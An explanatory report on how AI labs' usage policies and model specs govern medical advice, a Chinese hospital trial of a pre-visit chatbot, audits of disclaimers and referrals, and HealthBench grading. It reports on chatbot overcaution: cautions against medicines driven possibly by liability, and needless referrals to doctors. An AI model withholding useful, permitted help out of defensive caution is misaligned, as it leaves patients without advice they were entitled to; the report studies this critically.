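OpenAI had a rule on medical advice before WHO published its requests to developers, and it was stricter than any the company has written since. In early 2023, OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from telling people whether they had a certain health condition and from giving instructions for treating or curing one. OpenAI's reason was that it had not fine-tuned its models (trained them further for a particular job) to provide medical information.

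Read literally, the ban covered most of what a patient might want from a chatbot. An app built on OpenAI's model could not tell a user that a ring-shaped rash was probably ringworm, even if a dermatologist had checked the answer. The same policy did allow OpenAI's customers to offer tailored legal or financial advice if a qualified person reviewed it.

### From a ban on diagnosis to a licence

OpenAI moved medicine into the more lenient group in January 2024. Companies building on its models could provide "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" only if a qualified professional reviewed the advice and the company disclosed that AI had helped to produce it. The quoted phrase is from the January 2025 version of the rules, as reported by CTV News.

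The next version took effect on 29 October 2025, though OpenAI had put it on its website by 3 October. It prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional had "appropriate involvement".

The new wording was stricter in one respect, because a qualified person now needed a licence. An experienced medical researcher who had never registered as a doctor would no longer qualify. In other respects it was looser. OpenAI did not define "appropriate involvement", so a physician who helped to design a symptom checker but never saw its answers might arguably be enough. The clause also no longer required disclosure of the AI's role.

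OpenAI also merged its products' separate rules into one set, so a clause written for developers now applied to anyone who asked ChatGPT a question. It was unclear whether receiving advice from ChatGPT counted as using it for the "provision" of advice.

OpenAI settled that point in the November 2026 version. The clause now covers "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence. It doesn't apply to someone asking about their own cough, but a company selling an app that diagnoses coughs must appropriately involve a licensed professional. A new sentence forbids customers from stating or implying that the AI has professional credentials.

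The same revision widened a rule on automation, which in 2025 required human review of high-stakes medical decisions. The 2026 version extends this requirement to actions, transactions and submissions, which would include an AI agent cancelling a patient's repeat prescription.

### The false reports of October 2025

Many people took the October 2025 version to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. The betting platform Kalshi posted that "ChatGPT will no longer provide health or legal advice" but later deleted the post, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air, No ChatGPT Health or Legal Information Ban*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that some lawyers celebrated, although ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request.

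CLEAR, an association for people who regulate licensed occupations, published a similar version in a notice headed *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*. The restriction was actually OpenAI's own rule for its customers.

Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that "model behavior remains unchanged" and that this was not a new change to the company's terms. He was right about the model, since a usage policy doesn't alter what a model has learned to write, but only partly right about the terms. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* points out that older policies had similar warnings but didn't mention a licence. OpenAI had also changed who had to follow the clause and what kind of professional had to be involved.

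### Anthropic, Google and Meta

An early version of Anthropic's policy applied its medical requirements to businesses that used its models to advise consumers. A "qualified professional in that field" had to review the content before consumers received it, and the business had to disclose that it was using AI.

The current policy applies to anyone who uses Claude to make what Anthropic calls a high-risk recommendation. In medicine, this includes diagnosing a condition, interpreting a person's symptoms or test results, and recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer remains responsible for the recommendation, and needs a licence only where the law requires one for that activity. The patient must be told clearly that AI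 produced the recommendation.

Anthropic lets companies use Claude without human review to explain how a disease or drug works, if they don't apply the explanation to the reader's circumstances, and to help patients understand a diagnosis that a clinician has already given them. An insurer can also use it without review to approve care that a doctor has ordered, but a refusal needs review. This difference suggests concern for patients, who may lose treatment if a refusal is mistaken, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. Another possible explanation is that California already requires a licensed clinician to make such refusals on medical grounds.

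Google spreads its rules over several documents. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy applies to everyone who uses its models. It bars claims of health expertise that are meant to mislead, and automated healthcare decisions that are made without human supervision and seriously damage someone's rights. Google's general terms tell users not to rely on its services for medical advice. Its cloud contract in 2025 was stricter and barred business customers from using generative AI for clinical purposes or as a substitute for professional medical advice.

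Meta has released models called Llama that people can download and run themselves. From Llama 2 in July 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta's terms of use barred the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", including medicine. Meta has little way of knowing what someone does with a downloaded copy, so this rule is much harder to enforce than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Meta's 2025 terms for its own chatbot barred users from soliciting medical advice, so a patient who described a symptom and asked what to do was probably breaking the terms. OpenAI's current clause restricts whoever sells the tool rather than the patient.

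### What the labs tell their models

In its first Model Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI told its models to give people information on medical, legal and financial matters without giving "regulated advice". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this as a developer-level rule in the February 2025 version. That meant a company building on the model could switch it off, but a member of the public using ChatGPT could not.

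OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) kept the rule. The model should inform people without giving "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also add a concise disclaimer that it is not a professional, recommend seeing one where appropriate, or do both.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with someone who gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. In the approved answer, the model explains that this typically results from orthostatic hypotension, a sudden fall in blood pressure. It lists common causes, suggests standing up slowly, and describes when to see a doctor. In the rejected answer, the model says in a single sentence that the user has orthostatic hypotension. That diagnosis may well be correct, but OpenAI objected to the answer's certainty and its lack of further help.

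The model could also break this rule by being too cautious. In another example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. OpenAI rejects an answer that only says the model isn't a licensed adviser and lists things to consider. The approved answer also declines to give direct advice, but offers some general guidance and help with the decision. A chatbot that replied to every symptom with "please see a doctor" would therefore have failed OpenAI's standard.

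OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec begins with three goals: to make models useful to people, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". The last goal appears in an overview, separate from the instructions to the model. Its inclusion makes it hard to argue that liability played no part in the medical rule, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the rule to avoid lawsuits.

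One of the five values in the October 2026 version is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In medicine, this could lead to quite different answers depending on whose norms the model follows. A doctor's professional norms include asking questions and then recommending something, while everyone else is expected to leave the recommendation to a doctor.

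Mowshowitz, who found little change in substance, quotes a passage in which OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but not to replace the user's judgement with its own. For a medical question, that would mean explaining clearly why a choice is dangerous and still leaving the choice to the patient.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is less guarded. The company wants Claude to give frank advice, "tailored to someone's specific situation" and based on real care instead of "defensive caution". It considers the risks of too much caution as real as the risks of causing harm, and it lists needless caveats among the faults Claude should avoid. Claude can also take account of who is asking. In Anthropic's example, it may allow more latitude on maximum medication doses when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor.

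Anthropic also protects itself, and more directly than OpenAI does. It asks Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to the company when deciding how to act, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight in its advice. The risk of a lawsuit could therefore, in principle, make a medical answer from Claude more cautious.

### Whether to stop a blood thinner before dental work

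Suppose a 70-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because she has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. She is having a tooth removed on Thursday and asks a chatbot whether she should stop the drug first.

For a simple extraction, the usual advice is to keep taking the drug, because the dentist can normally control the bleeding with pressure and stitches, while stopping the drug raises her risk of a stroke. Before more extensive surgery, a dentist may ask a patient to delay or skip a dose. This depends on the procedure, her kidneys and her other medicines, and she shouldn't stop taking the drug without asking the dentist or the prescribing doctor.

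The documents treat her question differently depending on whose chatbot she is using.

| Document | She asks a start-up's chatbot built on the lab's model | She asks the lab's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy (November 2026) | The start-up needs a licensed professional's "appropriate involvement" | The clause on licensed advice does not cover her |
| Anthropic's usage policy (November 2026) | A qualified person must review the answer first, and the start-up must tell her that AI produced it | The requirements are for people who provide recommendations, so they probably do not cover her |
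| Google's terms (2024 and 2025) | The cloud contract bars clinical use | She should not rely on the answer |
| Meta's terms (2025) | The start-up must not engage in unlicensed practice | She should not have asked for medical advice |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) | The model informs her without deciding for her, unless the start-up switches this rule off | The model informs her without deciding for her, and suggests a professional where appropriate |
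| Claude's constitution (January 2026) | The model gives frank, tailored advice within any limits the start-up sets | The model gives frank, tailored advice |

Under the 2025 Model Spec, a good answer would explain that dentists usually keep patients on the drug for a simple extraction, warn her about strokes, and tell her to check with the dentist or prescriber before changing anything. An answer that said only "keep taking it" would probably be right, but it would still break the rule if OpenAI treated her question as it treated the dizzy user's.

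Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, so Claude might first ask why she takes the drug and what the dentist is planning. It could then tell her that she should most likely continue, and that she definitely shouldn't stop on her own. This is a medication recommendation based on her circumstances, so a start-up that passed it on without review would breach Anthropic's usage policy.

OpenAI's documents conflict in another way. The 2025 Model Spec lets the start-up tell the model to drop its caution and give her a definite instruction, but the usage policy bars the start-up from offering her that instruction unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Without that involvement, the model would still follow the start-up's direction, and the start-up would be breaking its agreement with OpenAI.

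Separate rules for the model and the customer make sense because a model usually has no information about whether a pharmacist will check its answer before a patient sees it. If it refused to discuss doses whenever that information was missing, it would be useless to the pharmacist too. A usage policy can instead require the company that built the service to arrange the check.

That doesn't explain why the woman needs a professional's review when she uses a start-up's app, but not when she uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. Her risk of a stroke is the same. The labs could reply that they know their own products and can monitor them, whereas a start-up might present the model as a doctor or give it bad instructions. This is a fair argument for watching start-ups closely, but a weaker one for having no professional review in the labs' own services, which far more people use.

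### A liability shield or protection for patients

Lawyers who commented on the October 2025 version mostly saw it as a way to protect OpenAI. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Government that the company meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, thought OpenAI might be able to countersue a user for breaking its terms, though he doubted the wording would be enough to defeat a claim. They were talking mainly about legal advice, but the clause treats medical advice the same way.

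The best evidence for their view is OpenAI's own reply to the rumours, which said that the model answered health questions as before. If so, patients using ChatGPT were no safer on 29 October than on the 28th. Only their legal position could have changed, and any change would have been for the worse.

*OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, advice from the law firm Baker Donelson to organisations that use AI, accepts that OpenAI was trying to limit its liability. But the firm also thinks that keeping a licensed provider involved reduces the risk to patients. This is plausible for products that other companies build. A clinic that has a nurse check each AI-written reply will catch some mistakes, and the clause gives OpenAI grounds to cut off a clinic that skips this check.

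The protection depends on enforcement, which appears to be weak. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) studied medical GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that outsiders make and offer in OpenAI's store. The study found 6,233 of them in January 2026 and selected 1,500: the 1,000 most used, 250 from the middle of the range and the 250 least used. An automated system then scored each GPT's risk of breaking OpenAI's usage policies, based on its name, description and suggested questions.

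Of the 1,000 most popular GPTs, 54.3% scored above the researchers' threshold, compared with 33.6% of the least used. OpenAI might not have found a breach in every case. The researchers used a language model to score the GPTs, set the threshold by statistical clustering, and covered the usage policies generally, not only the clause on licensed advice. Even so, the store was offering GPTs with names like "Instant Diagnosis AI" three months after the clause took effect, so the clause can't have been keeping many such products away from patients.

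The November 2026 revision fits the protective reading better. It limits the clause to people who build or offer tools for others, so OpenAI can no longer easily argue that a patient broke the rule merely by asking a question. A company interested only in shielding itself would have had little reason to make that change. But OpenAI gave up little legal protection, because under its terms of use people still rely on its output at their own risk and can recover only limited damages.

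Anthropic's requirements look more like patient safety rules. A reviewer must check the advice before it reaches the patient and be able to change it, and the patient must know that AI was used. The requirements also protect Anthropic, because the reviewer "remains responsible" for accuracy. Labs have good reason to prefer rules that do both. Patients who use the labs' own chatbots are the only group with neither a reviewer nor anyone else to hold responsible.

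### Where the licence wording came from

The wording of OpenAI's licence clause suggests that it did not come from doctors' organisations, although they had been calling for human oversight of medical AI for years. The clause refers to a "licensed professional", which includes nurses, pharmacists and lawyers. The AMA is unlikely to have drafted it that way, because its delegates are particular about the word "physician". The clause also doesn't contain "augmented intelligence" or any other phrase particular to medicine. OpenAI explained the October 2025 revision only as a move to a universal set of policies.

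The language of licences and tailored advice comes from the law, especially the law about lawyers. OpenAI's early 2023 policy banned the "unauthorized practice of law" (doing a lawyer's work without a licence) and tailored legal advice without review in the same line. American courts have long distinguished general information from advice to a particular client. Bloomberg Government describes the 1967 conviction of a non-lawyer over a best-selling book about estate planning. A higher court overturned the conviction on free-speech grounds and noted that the author had no relationship with any particular reader.

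OpenAI first applied the word "tailored" to legal and financial advice, and a year later to medical advice. Meta was using "unlicensed practice" by July 2023, more than two years before OpenAI's clause mentioned a licence. Anthropic requires a licence only "where applicable law requires one". OpenAI may also have followed a competitor, since Baker Donelson considers OpenAI's October 2025 clause similar to changes Anthropic had announced in August 2025.

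New state laws are another likely source of OpenAI's requirement that a licensed professional be involved. Since January 2025, California has required healthcare providers to put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages that contain clinical information, and to tell patients how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and approved are exempt. In 2025, Illinois prohibited AI therapy unless a licensed professional delivers the service. OpenAI's lawyers would have known about both laws when they wrote the requirement.

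A third law, in force in California since January 2026, bars developers from using terms that falsely suggest an AI has a healthcare licence. OpenAI's sentence about credentials, added that autumn, closely resembles it. A medical body did play a part in this law, as the California Medical Association was one of the bill's sponsors. If the association influenced OpenAI, it did so through the legislature, and more on how an AI product may be presented to patients than on what advice it may give.

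## A hospital experiment on what cautious chatbot advice does

Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before they see a doctor, so its cautious answers can affect their treatment. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at a large public hospital in Sichuan, in south-western China. They found that patients who could use a chatbot before their appointment received fewer prescriptions and more tests. They call advice "directional" when it leans consistently one way, and they attribute the chatbot's lean to AI developers' fear of lawsuits. The evidence for the change in treatment is much stronger than the evidence for that explanation.

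### How the trial worked

The hospital's outpatient doctors handle about 900 visits a day. Patients book directly with a specialist, without a family doctor to guide them, and the average consultation lasts about nine minutes. Farmers made 44% of the visits in the trial, and the researchers expected few patients to be using AI already.

The trial ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 and randomised doctors first, then patients. The researchers assigned 117 doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. Patients of the unexposed doctors never received the chatbot, while patients who booked online with an exposed doctor were randomly assigned to receive a link to it or not. The researchers could therefore compare patients who saw the same doctor, across 5,828 completed visits with a link and 5,838 without. Comparison with the unexposed group showed that seeing chatbot users did not change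 how doctors treated their other patients.

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Users were more likely to be young, male and in work.

The researchers had registered their plan that May, in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025). Registration makes it harder to pick outcomes after seeing the results, and the plan listed prescriptions and tests among its outcomes. Its stated public aim was to study whether language models improve the quality of medical services, and it did not mention liability or directional advice.

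### What the chatbot told patients

Two-thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11.4% of messages and tests in 8.5%, but the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each reply recommended a treatment or test and whether the reply cautioned against it. A reply could do both, for example by suggesting a drug for fever and warning about its side effects.

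| Topic | Share of replies mentioning it | Recommended with no caution | Any caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Ordinary medicines | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |

The last two columns are percentages of the replies that mentioned the topic. The scoring rules probably exaggerate the contrast a little. A list of tests with the purpose of each counted as a recommendation, while a statement that a drug was unnecessary or wouldn't work counted as a caution. So telling someone with a cold that antibiotics don't kill viruses would have counted as a caution against antibiotics, even though it is true. But the scoring rules could hardly produce a gap as wide as 3.3% to 90.8%.

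### What changed at the visit

Offering a chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, against an average of 87%. Prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.2 points from 18%, and antibiotics by 1.5 points from 13%. The share of visits with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Spending on medicines fell by about 7 yuan a visit. Spending on tests rose by about 6 yuan, though this increase in spending could be due to chance. Total spending, about 206 yuan a visit, did not change measurably.

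Testing rose by about 9 points among doctors who had told the researchers that medical knowledge patients pick up elsewhere is "very helpful", compared with less than 1 point among other doctors. This suggests that the chatbot affected testing through what patients said and asked for in the consulting room. In a survey, four out of five users who responded said they had told the doctor about the chatbot.

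At the patients' later visits, between October and December, the difference in prescriptions had disappeared. Patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test, but the evidence for this is weak.

It is unclear whether any of this was good for patients. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe, so some of the prescriptions that patients did not receive were probably unnecessary, but the researchers did not judge whether each prescription or test was appropriate. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, though the difference is only marginally significant. It could mean that they were better or that they had gone elsewhere.

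### From the offer to actual use

The 4.6-point fall is an average over everyone who received the link, including the large majority who ignored it. Among 1,000 such visits, 46 fewer would end with a prescription, and patients would have used the chatbot before about 170. If all 46 belong to those 170, using the chatbot lowered the chance of a prescription by 46/170, or about 27 percentage points:

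effect of using it = effect of being offered it ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 points

For tests, the same calculation gives 2.7 ÷ 0.17, or about 16 points. The statistical uncertainty grows by the same factor, so the 95% confidence interval for prescriptions is about 19 to 34 points.

The calculation assumes that the offer changed nothing for people who didn't use the chatbot. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, and randomisation doesn't guarantee it. The hospital also sent patients a message encouraging them to use the tool before their visit. If that message led some of them to prepare questions or search online instead, part of the fall occurred among patients who didn't use the chatbot, and the estimate of 27 points is too high. The estimate also applies only to the kind of people who chose to use the chatbot, and others, such as an older farmer who ignored the link,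 might have reacted quite differently.

The conversation logs are another reason to treat the larger number carefully. At most about 800 of the chatbot's 1,192 replies, which came from 956 visits, cautioned against any kind of medicine. If those cautions caused the whole fall, roughly three in ten of the patients who received one must have left without a prescription they would otherwise have got. That would be a remarkably strong response to conversations that mostly consisted of one question and one answer. The 4.6-point figure doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is safer to quote.

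### Less willing to follow the doctor

In the survey, 83.3% of patients who had been offered the chatbot were very satisfied with their visits, compared with about 86% of the others. They were also less likely to say they would follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5%, compared with 90%). After adjusting for differences between patients and doctors, the researchers estimated a statistically significant fall of 4.1 points in intended compliance, but the fall in satisfaction was not statistically significant.

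Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with the chatbot answered less often than those without it. Hospital records show that both groups bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests at similar rates. The patients may have expressed doubts that they didn't act on.

Doctors in the exposed group more often said that patients described their symptoms very clearly, but less often that patients were very compliant. Only 171 doctors answered, so these differences are suggestive at best.

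### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the caution

Chen and colleagues reason that a developer could face a legal claim if its model recommends a drug that harms someone. Recommending a needless blood test carries little such risk, and the patient or the health system pays for the test. They point out that the version of OpenAI's Model Spec that applied during the trial listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims.

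But nobody outside the project can tell whether OpenAI's rules influenced this chatbot, because Chen and colleagues don't name the model. They say only that a start-up adapted a "widely used general-purpose architecture" for healthcare. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, so the model was more likely Chinese, and its developer may have had different rules or none. The start-up or the hospital could also have asked for caution, since either might have to answer a patient's complaint.

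It isn't clear that OpenAI's rule against definitive medical advice would have produced this pattern, because the rule did not distinguish drugs from tests. OpenAI did tell its models not to recommend specific medication in conversations about mental health. About a quarter of the doctors in the trial were psychiatrists, but Chen and colleagues don't report the conversations of the psychiatrists' patients separately.

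To check whether other chatbots showed the same pattern, the researchers sent patients' opening messages to six well-known models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Every model recommended tests freely, with no caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, compared with 10% to 56% for medicines. Chen and colleagues argue that every developer has the same medical evidence, so differences this large between models must reflect design choices.

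That is a fair inference, but developers make design choices for many reasons. The two OpenAI models in the comparison differed widely, although the company had the same interest in avoiding lawsuits with both. GPT-4o recommended medicines without caution more than half the time, partly because the scoring counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations. GPT-5.5, a later model, was the closest of the six to the hospital's cautious chatbot. Claude also recommended tests much more freely than medicines, although Anthropic's constitution for it, as quoted by The Decoder, rejects "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

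Ordinary medical caution explains the warnings about drugs at least as well. The chatbot was answering people before a doctor had examined them for that visit, and a careful doctor would also hesitate to name a drug over the telephone. Antibiotics don't work against viral infections, and overuse breeds resistant bacteria. The evidence on traditional Chinese medicine is less standardised. Since July 2026, Chinese regulators have refused to re-register traditional medicines that lack clear information about side effects and who shouldn't take them, which may affect over 70% of approved products. A model could have learned all these cautions from medical writing, without any input from lawyers.

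The chatbot's favorable treatment of tests is harder to explain as good medicine. It almost never mentioned a drawback, even though CT scans expose patients to radiation and a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy. The liability argument is stronger here, but the chatbot may simply have been preparing people for an appointment by describing the tests a doctor might order.

Another study makes it less likely that fear of lawsuits alone explains chatbots' medical advice. *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The study ran 384 trials with simulated patients who had asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain, according to a summary from the Australian university UNSW (2025). ERNIE Bot recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9% of consultations, as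 Chen and colleagues' argument would predict, but it also recommended unnecessary medicines in 57.8%. Under standardised conditions, ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all overprescribed more than human doctors, so if fear of lawsuits steers chatbots away from drugs, it doesn't do so reliably.

### The comparison with defensive medicine

Doctors have long faced a similar suspicion. Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or withholds out of concern about a malpractice claim, and *The Defensive Practice of Medicine*, an early article on the subject, asked whether it was real. A surgeon might order a scan she thinks unnecessary so that no one can accuse her of missing a tumour, or turn away a patient whose operation is likely to go badly. The hospital chatbot similarly recommended many tests and few risky treatments.

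The incentives of doctors and AI labs differ somewhat. A doctor who orders a scan has a result to show a court, while a chatbot that suggests one leaves the decision, and most of the responsibility, to somebody else. Doctors also see some of the consequences of excessive testing, because insurers query the bills and anxious patients come back, whereas an AI lab sees almost none. Doctors know that courts will judge them by the standard of care, but courts have not settled what an AI lab owes its chatbot's users. That uncertainty could make the lab's lawyers either more relaxed or more nervous.

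Motive is hard to prove in both cases, because a doctor who fears being sued may order the same scan as one who is being thorough. Economists have dealt with this by comparing care before and after a state limits malpractice damages. If doctors then order fewer tests and patients do just as well, fear probably caused some of the earlier testing. Chen and colleagues did not have the equivalent for chatbots, which would be to compare a model's answers before and after its developer's legal risk changed, with everything else held constant.

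Doctors in Sichuan may have ordered some of the extra tests as defensive medicine. A patient who arrives with a chatbot's advice and seems ready to argue might look like someone who could complain later. Chen and colleagues think this explanation is less likely, because testing rose mainly among doctors who welcomed patients' outside knowledge, but their study design can't rule it out.

### How often models add disclaimers

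*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that newer models say "I am not a doctor" less often, although one might expect the opposite if labs were becoming more worried about lawsuits. In early 2025, the researchers asked models released since 2022 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, and ignored suggestions to see a doctor.

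Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. The 2022 figure is less reliable because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate kept falling in later years, when several models were tested. Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why, since labs don't publish enough about how they train their models.

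Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 2.5% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, the lowest rate for any topic, and in 12.6% of answers about mental health. A company worried mainly about lawsuits over drugs would presumably have added disclaimers more often to the medication answers than to the mental health ones.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match their own results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is still a fall but a much smaller one.

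Models still send people to doctors. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave four models 227 questions from real patients (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. The advice was more pressing for more urgent cases, but most models usually told people to see a doctor even when the raters thought online advice was enough to begin with. Reis and colleagues warn that these referrals could add to unnecessary use of health services.

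The two audits are compatible because one counted disclaimers and the other counted referrals. xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test, but in the later audit 89% of its answers told the patient plainly or urgently to see a professional. OpenAI's rule accepted either a disclaimer or a referral, so a model that gave referrals could omit disclaimers and still comply.

Other counts of how often chatbots give disclaimers vary widely with the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test on low back pain, reported disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers involving images. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, reported them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers.

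It is also uncertain how much disclaimers help. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which they barely affected people's behaviour and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a professional. In the Sichuan trial, the chatbot's screen displayed a reminder that a qualified doctor should decide on treatment, but patients with access to the chatbot were still less inclined to follow their doctor's advice.

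Researchers have asked for disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues want one in every medical answer, and Reis and colleagues consider a generic disclaimer or a referral the minimum standard. Reis and colleagues also describe professional standards for disclaimers as "largely undeveloped", so labs were probably not responding to a detailed demand from a medical body. WHO's 2024 guidance came fairly close to such a demand, but it offered warnings and referrals only as one way for a developer to stay out of medicine. These audits suggest that most models still direct people to a doctor, but that explicit warnings became less common after WHO published its guidance.

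## Tests of medical answers written by physicians

Counting an answer's disclaimers and referrals doesn't measure the quality of the rest. Two prominent tests rely on doctors to decide what a good answer contains. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, measures how much of a good answer a model supplies. NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) estimates how badly a patient could fare if a doctor followed a model's advice exactly. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other academic centres developed NOHARM and revised it in July 2026.

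### How OpenAI built HealthBench

OpenAI worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Together they covered 26 specialties and 49 languages. They took part as individuals, not on behalf of any association. National Law Review's *HealthBench* says they helped to define the criteria, wrote the rubrics, and compared the automated grading with their own judgement.

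HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, in which the user is sometimes a member of the public and sometimes a health professional. OpenAI generated some of them with software and took others from people who were trying to make models fail. It then selected the harder conversations, so a HealthBench score doesn't measure how well a chatbot handles the questions it gets on an ordinary day.

Each conversation has a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the points can be positive or negative. Each criterion covers one expectation, such as stating a fact correctly or sending the patient to urgent care. The doctors wrote 48,562 different criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

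Take the man with the tight chest again, and suppose his rubric had three criteria:

- +10 if the answer tells him to call an ambulance now
- +5 if it asks about breathlessness or pain in the arm or jaw
- −8 if it tells him the cause is probably indigestion

A chatbot replies that he probably has indigestion but should call an ambulance now to be safe. This answer meets the first and third criteria, so it earns 10 − 8 = 2 points. The maximum counts only the positive points, 10 + 5 = 15, so the answer scores 2 out of 15, or about 13%. OpenAI averages these scores over all the conversations.

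OpenAI also reports results for seven themes: emergency referrals, asking for missing context, global health, tasks with health data, adapting to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and choosing how much detail to give. It separately breaks down results by the five qualities that the doctors rewarded: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context, and following instructions.

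### A model as examiner

When a new model is tested, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades each answer against each criterion, and doctors don't read the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grades matched doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades matched one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between doctors and between doctors and the model. Two people answering yes or no by tossing coins would agree half the time, so matching the rate at which doctors agree with each other is a lower standard than it sounds.

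Borgohain and Mariathas examined 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 of the doctors. They calculated that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was most common on two questions that may matter most to a patient's safety: whether an answer had asked for enough context (30%) and whether it had handled an emergency referral properly (25.8%).

Differences in doctors' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so a few unusually lenient doctors did not cause the disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question lacked information or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. OpenAI could reduce disagreement a little by writing clearer questions, but most of it depended on the particular case in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict.

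OpenAI replies that disagreement is "inherent in the exercise", because doctors differ in their specialties, their tolerance of risk and their idea of a good response. This is a reasonable defence of the grading model, which can't agree with every doctor when the doctors disagree among themselves. It also means that a difference of a point or two between models' scores deserves little attention.

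### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 scored about 60% and GPT-4o, a model many people were then using in ChatGPT, scored 32%. OpenAI later published a comparison that included GPT-5 and two subsets of the test. One subset contains 1,000 especially hard conversations, and the other uses only criteria that at least two doctors validated.

| Model | Full test | Hard conversations | Validated criteria |
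|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

A company could make GPT-4o look useless or nearly perfect by choosing which column to quote. Some of the answers behind GPT-4o's score of zero may still have had value, since penalties can cancel points an answer has earned.

Average scores also hide how much a model's answers to the same question vary, and a patient who asks once could get the worst one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, stresses that performance fell by a third in OpenAI's worst-case test, which counts only the worst of several answers to the same question.

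OpenAI also had doctors write answers, and those written without AI scored below the best models' answers. Doctors could still improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors' answers. But doctors rarely write long replies to strangers, and a rubric gives credit for every useful point the writer remembers to include, so the comparison measures skill at writing chatbot answers more than skill at treating patients.

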